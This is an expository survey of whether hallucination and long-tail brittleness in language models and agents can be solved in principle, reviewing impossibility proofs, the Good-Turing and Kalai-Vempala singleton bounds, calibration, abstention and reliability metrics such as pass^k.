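# Hallucination and long-tail brittleness in large language models and agents as of 2026, and whether they can be solved

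## Background: hallucination, rare cases and what "unsolved in principle" can mean

A large language model is a program that produces text after training on a very large body of writing. One of its characteristic faults is hallucination, which means stating something false or unsupported as fact. Another is brittleness, which means handling one case but failing on a nearly identical one, or succeeding at a request today and failing at the same request tomorrow. Both faults persist in systems that do very hard intellectual work, an unevenness researchers call "jagged intelligence", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field.

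People disagree about whether these faults can be removed. Some think hallucination is inherent to language models. Others attribute it to how companies train and grade their models, which they could change. Part of the disagreement is about terms, because different authors use "hallucination", "inevitable" and even "model" to mean different things.

### From text prediction to agents

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The resulting base model continues a text the way similar texts tend to continue. After "The capital of France is", it puts nearly all the probability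 on "Paris". After the first line of an obituary for someone who doesn't appear in the training data, it spreads the probability over many plausible dates and places, then picks one. The training objective rewards assigning high probability to the text that actually came next and has no separate term for whether that text is true.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucinations to the attempt to match the overall distribution of text, whatever method the model uses. They reject the explanation that models make these errors because they generate text one word at a time, since human speakers do that too.

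In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, ratings from people or other models, and tasks that software can score.

An agent runs a language model in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a database query or a command that runs code. It outputs a tool call, the surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model outputs the next call. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes an agent's task by four components: a description in ordinary language, a starting state, a set of tools, and a verifier that compares the final state with the starting one and returns success or failure. For example, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets up an imaginary airline with a booking database, a written policy and a simulated customer. The customer wants to change a basic economy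 flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and then propose cancelling and rebooking. The agent can fail by altering the wrong reservation, even if it tells the customer nothing false.

### False to the world, or false to the document

According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the meaning of "hallucination" shifted when models moved from narrow tasks to open-ended writing. What a test measures still depends partly on the definition it uses.

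Faithfulness usually means agreement with a given source, and factuality means agreement with reality. Translations and summaries have a source text, so a reader can check their faithfulness by comparing the two. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the regulator approved it in 2019. Checking a claim about the world requires some outside authority. A statement can be true even if it is unfaithful to its source, as *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) makes explicit.

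*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the combinations with the Olympic Games. If a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and a user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is correct about the world but unfaithful to the source. If there is no document, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host, the answer is out of date but consistent with its training data. In another example, a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop, and the model praises its collection of novels.

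Bang and colleagues compare a model's output with the prompt and the training data rather than with the world, so they count the Mars case and the bookshop as hallucinations but not the Tokyo answer. The broader usage covers any false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, including the Tokyo answer. It suits the question of whether people can rely on what they read, because a reader cannot see which kind of error occurred. The narrower usage is more useful for fixing errors, because it separates those that need different fixes. Retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to use when it answers, would correct the Tokyo answer but would do little for a model that overrides the documents it has.

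### Rare facts and near misses

The long tail consists of the many facts or situations that are each rare but together common. Einstein's birthday, for example, appears in many texts, while an ordinary person's may appear only once, in an obituary, or not at all. Few people are as famous as Einstein, so a question about a randomly chosen person's birthday is nearly always about a fact in the tail.

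A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. The missing mass is the probability that the next true fact drawn from the world is absent from the training data. Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from singletons. If 200 of 1,000 recorded facts appear only once, the chance that the next fact will be new is roughly 20%.

Agents can be brittle even on familiar tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". Another agent might break because a database returned its columns in a different order. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, the paper divides reliability into consistency (the same result on repeated runs), robustness (steady performance when wording or conditions change slightly),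 predictability (confidence that tracks success) and safety (limits on how bad a failure gets). Brittleness covers failures of consistency and robustness. The paper treats all four properties as separate from ability, so a very capable system may be unreliable and a less capable one may be dependable within its range.

### Calibration and abstention

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Likewise, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

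A calibrated model can still make errors. If a model knows nothing about a stranger's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365, it is perfectly calibrated, but if it has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated too, but nearly useless. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures.

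The sensible response to the stranger's birthday is abstention, which means declining to answer or outputting "I don't know". As Bang and colleagues observe, this prevents false content but adds no knowledge. When it pays depends on what a mistake costs. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the cost in the instructions as a confidence target *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

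*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points and guessing is a bad bet. Ordinary right-or-wrong marking sets the target at zero, and there any guess with some chance of success beats abstaining.

A count of hallucinations means little on its own, because a model that always abstains makes no false statements. Any claim about a limit therefore has to account for both the model's errors and its useful answers.

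### One success in four, or four in four

Two other measures use repeated attempts at each task. pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in *k* attempts. pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for agents, is the share that it solves in all *k* attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) describes them as occasional and consistent success.

If a system solves a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that four attempts all fail is 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand, so the chance of at least one success (pass@4) is 99.99%. The chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. Raising pass^4 to 99% would require a single-attempt success rate of about 99.75%.

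Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on whether something independent of the model, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a person, can check its output. If the checker reliably rejects wrong attempts, one success is enough and pass@k is the relevant figure. An agent that handles refunds gets one attempt per customer, usually with nobody checking its work, so pass^k is closer to what the business experiences.

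*ReliabilityBench* warns that the independence assumption often fails. Average success also hides how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 90%. An agent that solves every task nine times in ten has the same average, but if its runs are independent, its pass@4 is 99.99% and its pass^4 is 65.6%. The first agent's owner can find the tasks it fails and work around them, while the second agent may fail on any task. Yao and colleagues therefore estimate both measures task by task from actual runs. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four runs contain only successes, so pass^4 for that task is 21%. Every group contains at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%.

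### Three readings of "unsolved in principle"

In its weakest sense, "unsolved in principle" means that no system can be right on every possible question. This is the perfection reading, and mathematicians have proved theorems of this kind. Cossio concludes from them that developers should give up on eliminating hallucination and concentrate on managing it. The inference is shaky, because "every possible question" includes infinitely many questions that nobody will ask. If you toss a coin until it lands heads, infinitely many outcomes involve more than 20 tosses, yet their combined probability is about one in a million. Similarly, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that a model may be bound to fail on infinitely many inputs while the chance of meeting one of them shrinks towards zero as good training data accumulates.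 They concede that their proof can require a huge amount of data. They aim only to show that the failures people actually meet need some other explanation.

A stronger claim is that systems of this kind have an error floor well above zero on the questions people do ask. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives this floor reading a mathematical form. For a prompt *X* and a target output *Y*, the "reliability ceiling" of a task is

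*R*\* = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the prompt, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the part of that uncertainty which the prompt removes. No model can exceed the ceiling, whatever its size. The shortfall, 1 − *R*\*, has two parts. More context could remove one of them, and nothing could remove the other, because no determinate right answer exists. Arithmetic and formal proofs have no shortfall. Factual questions have one that retrieval or a clarifying question can close in principle. Creative writing and open-ended advice have a permanent one.

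This result is less serious for hallucination because the permanent limit applies to tasks such as writing a poem, where the output may disappoint but can barely be called a hallucination. But the ceiling only accounts for what the prompt leaves open. A model may perform far below it because a fact appeared only once in its training data, or never, and those gaps could instead be what sets a minimum rate of hallucination.

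Under the cost reading, errors can fall without limit, but too slowly or too expensively for demanding uses. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue for this reading from scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's size, data or computing power and its training loss (a score for how badly it predicts text). They take error to be proportional to the resource raised to the power −0.1, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as much of the resource, and cutting it tenfold takes ten billion times as much. A standard random-sampling simulation needs only a hundredfold increase for the same tenfold cut. On this basis, Coveney and Succi call scientific-grade reliability "intractable by any reasonable measure". They also acknowledge a weakness in the argument, which is that training loss is not an error rate and lower loss does not always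 mean better answers. For instance, loss depends partly on how well the model predicts which of several equally good wordings a text uses, which has no bearing on truth. The arithmetic also leaves out improvements that come from anything other than scale.

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described a smaller increase in effort in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He spoke of a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. By his rough count, five years at Tesla brought two or three nines. A determined company can sustain that slow pace, but it cannot sustain a ten-billionfold increase per nine. How many nines are enough depends on the job. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight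 hours, but few people need a program that drafts emails to be that reliable.

### Limits on models and limits on systems

Each of these readings can be true of one kind of system and false of another. A base model has to spread its probability over plausible text and then produce some of it, whereas a model that may abstain can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, but it is far less useful than a chatbot. It therefore disproves strict inevitability but leaves open how much usefulness a developer must give up to avoid hallucinations.

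A system that adds retrieval and checkers to a model has more ways to avoid errors than the model alone. Suppose a model solves a problem in only 10% of independent attempts, and a checker catches every wrong answer. Fifty attempts yield a correct answer 99.5% of the time, and otherwise the system can report failure. The model itself is no better, but its errors would reach the user only if the checker made a mistake.

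This works only where checkers exist, and no test suite covers questions about bookshops in Hong Kong. Retrieval also has gaps. Kalai and colleagues caution that search does not help a model count the letters in a word, and that when a search finds nothing, grading answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof can settle the perfection reading outright. It can also establish a floor, but only for the kinds of model and question it assumes. Whether real systems and users match those assumptions is an empirical question.

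Controlled tests measure error on chosen questions at a given date. If errors keep falling over a series of tests, that can be evidence against a high floor on the error rate, but no finite series can show that errors will fall without limit. A score that stops improving is ambiguous, because the test itself may be at fault. Stanford HAI lists invalid questions, contamination (test questions that leaked into the training data), saturation (scores too high to tell models apart) and a weak connection to real-world usefulness. If 3% of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 97% and appears to be stuck at a 3% error rate. Experiments that change one thing, such as permission to abstain or access to documents, are the most direct way to find out whether a limit on the model also applies to the system.

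Observing systems in use shows which questions people ask and how often they ask them, and the floor reading is about those questions. Error rates are hard to calculate this way, because an error is recorded only if someone notices it and the number of correct answers is often unknown. Surveys are weaker evidence about what is possible, since experts can all be wrong about the same thing. They are better evidence about how much checking remains necessary, because people who use these systems at work know how much they still do.

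## Proofs that no computer program can answer everything correctly

In the 1930s, logicians proved that no computer program can solve certain problems in every case. Several recent papers apply similar techniques to hallucination. Most build on or dispute the proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024).

### A truth that contradicts every model on a list

Nobody has a formal definition of truth for ordinary language, so Xu and colleagues work in an invented "formal world". It consists of a function *f* that assigns exactly one correct answer to every possible string of text. For the question "Is a shark a fish or a mammal?", *f* might return "Fish".

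A model is also a function from strings to strings. The proof requires only that it be computable, meaning a program can work out its answer to any input in a finite number of steps. Training gives the model correct question-and-answer pairs from *f*, with no limit on the number of pairs or the training time. The model counts as hallucinating unless, at some stage of training, it answers every string correctly.

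The proof takes four steps:

1. List the models, with every stage of each model's training as a separate entry. The stages never end, so the list interleaves them: the first model untrained, the second model untrained, the first model after one training pair, the third model untrained, and so on.
2. List every possible question. Each is a finite string, so one can go through them in order of length.
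3. Draw a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, and fill in the answers.
4. Go down the diagonal, from the first model's answer to the first question to the second model's answer to the second question and onwards. For each of these questions, define the truth as something other than the answer on the diagonal.

Here is a small version with three models and three questions about an imaginary town. The diagonal answers are in bold.

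| | Is the bridge open? | Is the bakery open? | Is the library open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **yes** | yes |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Each model gets two questions right and one wrong. In a longer list, each model is still wrong about the question that shares its number, so the hundredth model is wrong about the hundredth question. The list can include every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which, according to Xu and colleagues, covers all existing models.

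One error per model may seem harmless, but a second theorem shows that every model on the list can be made to err infinitely often. In this proof, the true answer to the nth question differs from the answers given by the first n models. Yes-or-no questions no longer suffice, but questions like "When does the library close?" would. The first model is then wrong about every question, and the hundredth is wrong about every question from the hundredth onwards. This is an extremely unfavourable case, because each model is right about at most a finite number of questions.

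Xu and colleagues prove that for any computable model there is some possible truth about which it errs. They do not prove that all computable models err about the same truth. That would be false within their framework, because their *f* is itself computable, so some program gives all of its answers. In the town, for example, a program D that answers "no, no, yes" is right about everything. Putting D on the list would require a fourth question and a truth that contradicts D's answer to it. However, no single training procedure can find the right program whatever the truth turns out to be. Suzuki and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which all computable models err about a single truth, but no program can compute that truth.

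Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hallucination is inevitable in reality, arguing that the formal world is part of the real one. In an email quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, they wrote that for any model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the theorem and calls hallucination-free models "mathematically impossible". Both statements go further than the diagonal argument, which constructs a possible world that each model gets wrong but gives no reason to think that world is ours.

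To connect the theorem with real tasks, Xu and colleagues look for problems that take too long to compute. One is listing every string of *n* letters made from "a" and "b". There are 2ⁿ of them, so a model whose running time grows only as a power of *n* must fail once *n* is large enough. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, telling them to answer directly and not write a script. Llama 2 failed at length three, and two versions of GPT-4 succeeded at length six but failed at seven. The full answer at length seven has only 128 strings, or 896 characters, which is far less than these models could output, so neither the answer's length nor the theorem can explain the failures.

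Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a similar criticism in Scientific American. He thought the proof appeared accurate but too broad to explain particular errors, since models also hallucinate on simple requests.

### Questions that no program can settle

Other papers use questions that someone might really ask. The best known is the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually finish on a given input or run forever. No program can answer this correctly in every case. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) uses the correct answers to the halting problem as its ground truth. A language model runs as a computer program, so it must get some of these answers wrong. It must also make infinitely many errors, because a programmer could correct any finite number of them with a lookup table, and the corrected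 model would then solve the halting problem.

In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) make the most sweeping claims. They argue that every stage of a model's work has some chance of hallucination that no engineering can remove. They say training data can never contain all true facts, a model cannot always find the right fact in its data or identify what the user means, no training can rule out false output, and no fact-checker can catch every error. In several of their proofs, they suppose that a program could always do the task, show how to use it to solve a problem known to be unsolvable, and conclude that no such program exists.

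The argument depends on treating a language model as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory and time. Real models have limited memory and time, and developers cap the length of their output, so anyone can find out whether a model will stop by running it up to the cap. Undecidability also means only that no single method works in all cases, which does not imply that a given model has some chance of error on a given question. A pocket calculator adds correctly even though it has no way to predict its output other than doing the sum. This is a counterexample to Banerjee and colleagues' reasoning that a model might output anything, including falsehoods, because it cannot predict its own output.

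Their definitions also make hallucination hard to avoid. In the proof about fact-checking, any output that differs from an "ideal" model's by even one character is a hallucination, even if it is a correct paraphrase. In the proof about training data, the model outputs the statement that true facts exist outside its training data. Banerjee and colleagues count this as a hallucination even if it is true, because nothing in the data can verify it.

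### Whether "I don't know" is an error

Xu and colleagues formally define a hallucination as anything other than the one correct answer, so "I don't know" counts as one unless *f* returns those words. In their discussion, however, they allow a model to decline any number of questions and accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But once a model answers a question outside its training data, they can construct a formal world in which that answer is wrong. This is true but weak, since it means that a model that gives 2 as the product of 1 and 2 hallucinates in a world where the product is 3.

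A program that is allowed to abstain can also avoid giving false answers to the halting problem. For example, a program could run the code it receives for up to an hour and output "halts" if the code finishes, "runs forever" if it can prove that the code is stuck in a loop, and "I don't know" otherwise. It would never state a falsehood, but the halting problem guarantees that it would have to abstain on infinitely many inputs, which limits how useful it can be.

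The same goes for arguments from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination research, infers that such statements will inevitably lead to hallucinations. Suzuki and colleagues reply that a model asked whether the continuum hypothesis is true can simply report that this claim about the sizes of infinite sets can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

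These limits apply to more than language models. The diagonal argument covers any computable function, including a search engine, a spreadsheet or a chess program. If human reasoning is computable, which philosophers dispute, it covers people too. Banerjee and colleagues extend their own argument to "oracle machines", hypothetical devices that can solve the ordinary halting problem. This is meant to strengthen the result, but it also makes the result less informative about language models, because a limit shared by all these systems cannot explain why one chatbot hallucinates more than another.

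### How often the bad questions come up

Xu and colleagues anticipated the objection that hallucinations might be negligible and answered it with their theorem about infinitely many errors. Suzuki and colleagues responded with their theorem that the questions a model gets wrong can be infinite in number and still almost never come up.

Each question can have a set of acceptable answers rather than one correct string. The theorem holds whatever those answers are, even if no program can compute which answers are acceptable. Questions come at random from some fixed probability distribution. The theorem states that there is a training method that, given enough data, brings the probability of hallucinating on the next question below any target above zero, with any desired confidence below 100%.

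The theorem requires enough training data, and the training questions must be drawn independently from the same distribution as users' later questions. Each training answer must also be acceptable, although Suzuki and colleagues think it would be enough if the most frequent answer to each question were. To calculate in advance how much data is enough, a developer needs to know something about how long the questions tend to be, though the length of the answers doesn't matter. Without that information about the questions, the error rate still falls as data accumulates, but nobody can predict when it will reach the target.

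The proof uses a deliberately crude program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer it receives and outputs a blank for any other question. It succeeds because every reasonably likely question eventually appears in the data, but that can take a very long time. Suppose that people write questions using only 26 letters and a space, and that 99.5% of the questions have at most 20 characters, the length of "Where is the library". By the paper's formula, about 10³⁴ training examples would guarantee an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence. By comparison, a large model's training text contains trillions of tokens, or roughly 10¹³.

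Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, if one assumes nothing about language, the amount of data needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the questions, whatever the training method. Below a certain amount of data, for every training method there is some set of correct answers and some distribution of questions for which the resulting model has at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong at least a quarter of the time. They stress that real models don't need this much data, because real language has regularities that a model can use. The theorem does not establish which regularities these are or how much data they save. Where hallucination is a practical problem, they attribute it to the data or the algorithm, including the amount of computation it needs, without saying which.

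Their framework also counts a blank answer as an error unless it is on the list of acceptable answers. If a blank counted as an abstention, Rote Memorizer would never hallucinate, like the database program of Kalai and colleagues, and more data would make it more useful.

### If the future differs from the past

The condition most open to challenge is that users' questions resemble the training questions. Bowen Xu (2025), who is not the Xu of the earlier paper, challenges it directly in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* and also rejects the diagonal argument. One objection to that argument is that real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a training set could in theory contain them all.

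Bowen Xu distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In false memorisation, a model contradicts something in its training data, and further training can correct it. In false generalisation, a model extends a pattern to a new case where it doesn't hold. An example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and expects this to continue, until the farmer kills it. Xu's argument depends on assuming an "open world", in which a system faces unlimited time, space and tasks, and the future may not match the past. It draws on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is better than another without assumptions about future cases.

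The open-world assumption is a reasonable description of the world, and it applies to people as much as to machines, as Bowen Xu points out. The argument establishes that a system that generalises cannot be guaranteed to be right, but not how often it will be wrong. The assumption is compatible with a system making false generalisations daily or once in a century. The turkey also would not have been hallucinating if it had predicted only that food would *probably* come.

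Bowen Xu replies that abstention is no solution, because nobody wants a machine that only repeats what it has memorised. A system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to double 1. That is true, but a system could do this sum and still decline to guess a stranger's birthday. Experiments are needed to show how well models can tell such cases apart. Xu also doubts that a second model trained to detect hallucinations would solve the problem, since it too would have to generalise to new cases. This is a good objection to trained detectors, but a weaker one to a proof checker, which applies fixed rules.

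### Four conditions that can conflict

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, sets learning aside and asks whether a model can combine the knowledge it already has without fault. The paper treats the parts of a neural network as bidders in an auction, each encoding some knowledge and competing to influence the answer. An ideal answer would meet four conditions:

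1. **Truthful reporting:** no part scores better by misrepresenting the knowledge it encodes.
2. **Information conservation:** the credits and charges for all the parts' contributions add up to zero, so that the answer contains no more confidence than the parts supplied.
3. **Participation:** no part with relevant knowledge loses by contributing it.
4. **Optimality:** the answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

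The proof relies on a theorem by the economists Green and Laffont. Roughly, if an auction's rules make honesty every bidder's best strategy and always select the best outcome, the payments cannot in general balance. Karpowicz shows that in a network the conflict arises when the query is "contested", meaning that all the parts share some relevant fact. All four conditions can hold together if each part has its own separate piece of the answer, or even if every two parts share a fact, as long as no fact is common to all.

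The proof depends mainly on the second condition, which is an accounting rule. Suppose that every part of a medical model encodes the same true warning about a drug. The query is contested, so the accounts do not balance, yet the best answer states the warning and is correct. The theorem establishes excess confidence, not falsehood, and Karpowicz states outright that it does not prove that every model or every query must fail. In the version for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the imbalance is always present, but its size depends on how the analyst divides the network into parts, even though the output stays the same.

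Karpowicz's opening example also suggests that the conflict is milder than the title implies. A user asks how trade talks between two countries ended, and the model has information about the talks but not their outcome. It could invent a 15% tariff cut, disclaim all knowledge, or reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz counts the last answer as a compromise because users may find it unsatisfying, but it is fine for someone who wants to avoid false statements.

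Karpowicz interprets Banerjee and colleagues as arguing that checking every fact in real time is practically impossible, rather than making a claim about how models produce answers. Karpowicz also distinguishes the paper's question from that of Xu and Suzuki, who ask whether a model can learn the truth from data.

### Perfection, floor or cost

Hallucination is unsolvable in principle if solving it means being right about every possible question in every possible world. The diagonal argument and the undecidability of the halting problem prove that no program can do this. But a program that is allowed to abstain can avoid wrong answers by declining to answer, so the proofs then limit only how useful it can be.

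These proofs do not support the floor reading, because none of them contains an estimate of how often a model will be wrong on the questions people ask. The theorem of Suzuki and colleagues shows that computability alone cannot create such a floor, at least when the training data is accurate, plentiful and typical of later use. Their exponential data requirement holds only for a learner that assumes nothing about language, so it is weaker evidence for the cost reading than it appears. The open-world argument gives a reason to expect some errors indefinitely, but no estimate of their frequency.

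Xu and colleagues acknowledge two restrictions that matter in practice. Their main theorem does not apply to models that get information from databases, search engines or other tools, since that information reaches the model outside the training pairs. It also does not explain hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities. For example, recalling a person's date of birth takes almost no computation. If some hallucination is unavoidable, rare facts like this are a more likely source of it than uncomputable problems.

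## Proofs that rare facts force errors

Unlike the diagonal argument and the halting problem, some proofs yield error rates, and they concern facts as ordinary as birthdays. If a fact follows no pattern and is absent from the training data, a model can only guess it. How often this happens depends on how many patternless facts the data leaves out.

### Estimating what the data left out

A simple argument justifies Turing's method of estimating the missing mass from singletons. If one statement is removed at random from a large set, the rest contain no copy of it exactly when it is a singleton. The share of statements that are singletons is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen statement would be new to someone who had read all the others. The next statement from the same source should be new about as often.

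I. J. Good published the method, now called the Good-Turing estimate, in 1953. Its error shrinks roughly as 1/√*n* for *n* statements, whatever their distribution, as long as they are independent draws. Web pages are not independent, because text is copied between them. Developers remove many duplicates before training, which also turns some repeated facts into singletons. The estimate is still the basis of the theory in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the work by Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature*.

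### The Kalai-Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned the estimate into a lower limit on hallucination. Their setting favours the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the world never changes, and there are no prompts, so the model simply produces statements. The facts are arbitrary ones, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the model's statements that are false is at least

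*M* − *C* − 3*r*/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*)

- *M* is the number of singletons divided by *n*, the number of training statements.
- *C* is miscalibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure it, one groups statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, then compares the model's probabilities with how often the statements in each group occur in real text.
- *r* is the ratio of true statements to plausible false ones. The paper writes it as *e*⁻ˢ and calls *s* the sparsity. The fewer truths there are among the falsehoods, the less this term takes off.
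- The last term allows for sampling error in the Good-Turing estimate.

Suppose there are one million training statements, 200,000 of them singletons, and the model's miscalibration is 3%. Suppose also that there are a million plausible falsehoods for every truth and we want 99% confidence (δ = 0.01).

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton share | 200,000 / 1,000,000 | 20% |
| Miscalibration | given | −3% |
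| Sparsity | 3 × 0.000001 / 0.01 | −0.03% |
| Sampling error | √(6 ln 600 / 1,000,000) | −0.62% |
| **Minimum hallucination rate** | | **16.35%** |

The reasoning starts from the singletons, which indicate that about 20% of real statements are unseen. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore produce unseen statements 20% of the time, and one with 3% miscalibration must do so at least 17% of the time. The model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that 17% is hallucination.

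The bound can't be much higher in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a crude program that is almost perfectly calibrated. In this example, it would repeat a memorised fact 80% of the time and pick a random unseen statement the other 20%, so it would hallucinate at most 20% of the time.

The most important assumption is regularity, which means that after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. This fails for facts with a pattern, such as the lunches of someone who eats the same thing every day. A weaker version allows some unseen statements to be more likely than average, but it weakens the bound. If the most likely statement were a hundred times more likely than average, the sparsity term in the example would grow from 0.03% to 3%. The bound also depends on false statements far outnumbering true ones. A birthday has only 364 wrong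 dates for each right one, so at 99% confidence the sparsity term would be 82% and the bound would be useless.

The bound does not force errors on two kinds of fact. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, so it need not guess at a sum it has never seen. Facts that the data repeats many times, such as the titles of published articles, contribute little to the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no statistical reason that models must invent references, one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination when they wrote. They suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause.

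Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections a constant fraction of the distinct items appears only once, however large the collection grows, so singletons may remain even when the training data covers the whole web. But the bound uses singletons as a share of all statements, including repeats, and that share can still fall. For instance, if the number of distinct facts grows as the 0.9 power of the number of statements, the singleton share falls as the −0.1 power, and halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. For a fixed source of facts, the bound is therefore better read as a guide to how much data lower error rates require than as a permanent floor on errors. It is also compatible with the theorem of Suzuki and colleagues, in which errors become negligible given enough data.

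### Producing valid text is harder than recognising it

Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to errors of every kind by comparing two tasks. One is to produce a valid text, and the other is to judge whether a given text is valid. Half the items in the judging test are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any base model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every text. A text counts as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. Then

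error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − *V*/*E* − *d*

where *V* is the number of valid texts. The last term, *d*, is a simpler measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the texts it judges valid and the share of real text that they make up.

The model can misjudge in two ways, and both lead to errors when it writes:

1. It accepts an error. It must then give that error a probability above 1/*E*. If it accepts 10% of all possible errors, it produces errors more than 10% of the time.
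2. It rejects a valid text. If the rejected valid texts make up 10% of real text, calibration forces the model to spend about 10% of its output on texts that it rejects. Few of those can be valid, because each has a probability of at most 1/*E* and valid texts are scarce. Most of that output is therefore errors too.

The factor of two appears because each kind of item makes up half of the judging test. A model that misjudges 10% of the items must produce errors at least 16.5% of the time if *V*/*E* is 0.5% and *d* is 3%.

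The inequality covers every cause of misjudgement, and some causes are easier to remove than others. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to choose "her mind" or "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of", and then do the same for a sentence that differs only in beginning with "He". The two words before the gap are the same in both sentences, so the model errs at least half the time on average. A model that uses the whole sentence doesn't have this problem. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and found the one D. A different model can avoid these errors, but no model that has only its training data to go on can work out a birthday that nobody wrote down.

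For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the singleton bound with prompts, in which some training answers are "I don't know" and abstaining is never an error. The singletons are questions that the data answers exactly once. With 99% confidence, the error rate is at least

*M* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *d*

where *E* is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and *N* is the number of training examples. For birthdays *E* is 364, so the second term is only 0.5%, and the bound works where the earlier one failed. The sampling term is larger, however. With a million examples, 20% singletons and 3% miscalibration, the minimum is 4.7%. With a billion examples and the same percentages, it is 15.9%. The theorem also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when they don't.

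### Models that are free to abstain

Both bounds subtract miscalibration, so they don't force errors on a model that is miscalibrated enough. Here "miscalibrated" only means that the model's output doesn't match the frequencies of real text, which isn't necessarily a defect. Suppose every question about a birthday in the training data is followed by a date, and a model answers "I don't know" whenever the person is obscure. The model is badly miscalibrated by this measure, but it makes no false statements, and the confidence it reports in its other answers may be exactly right.

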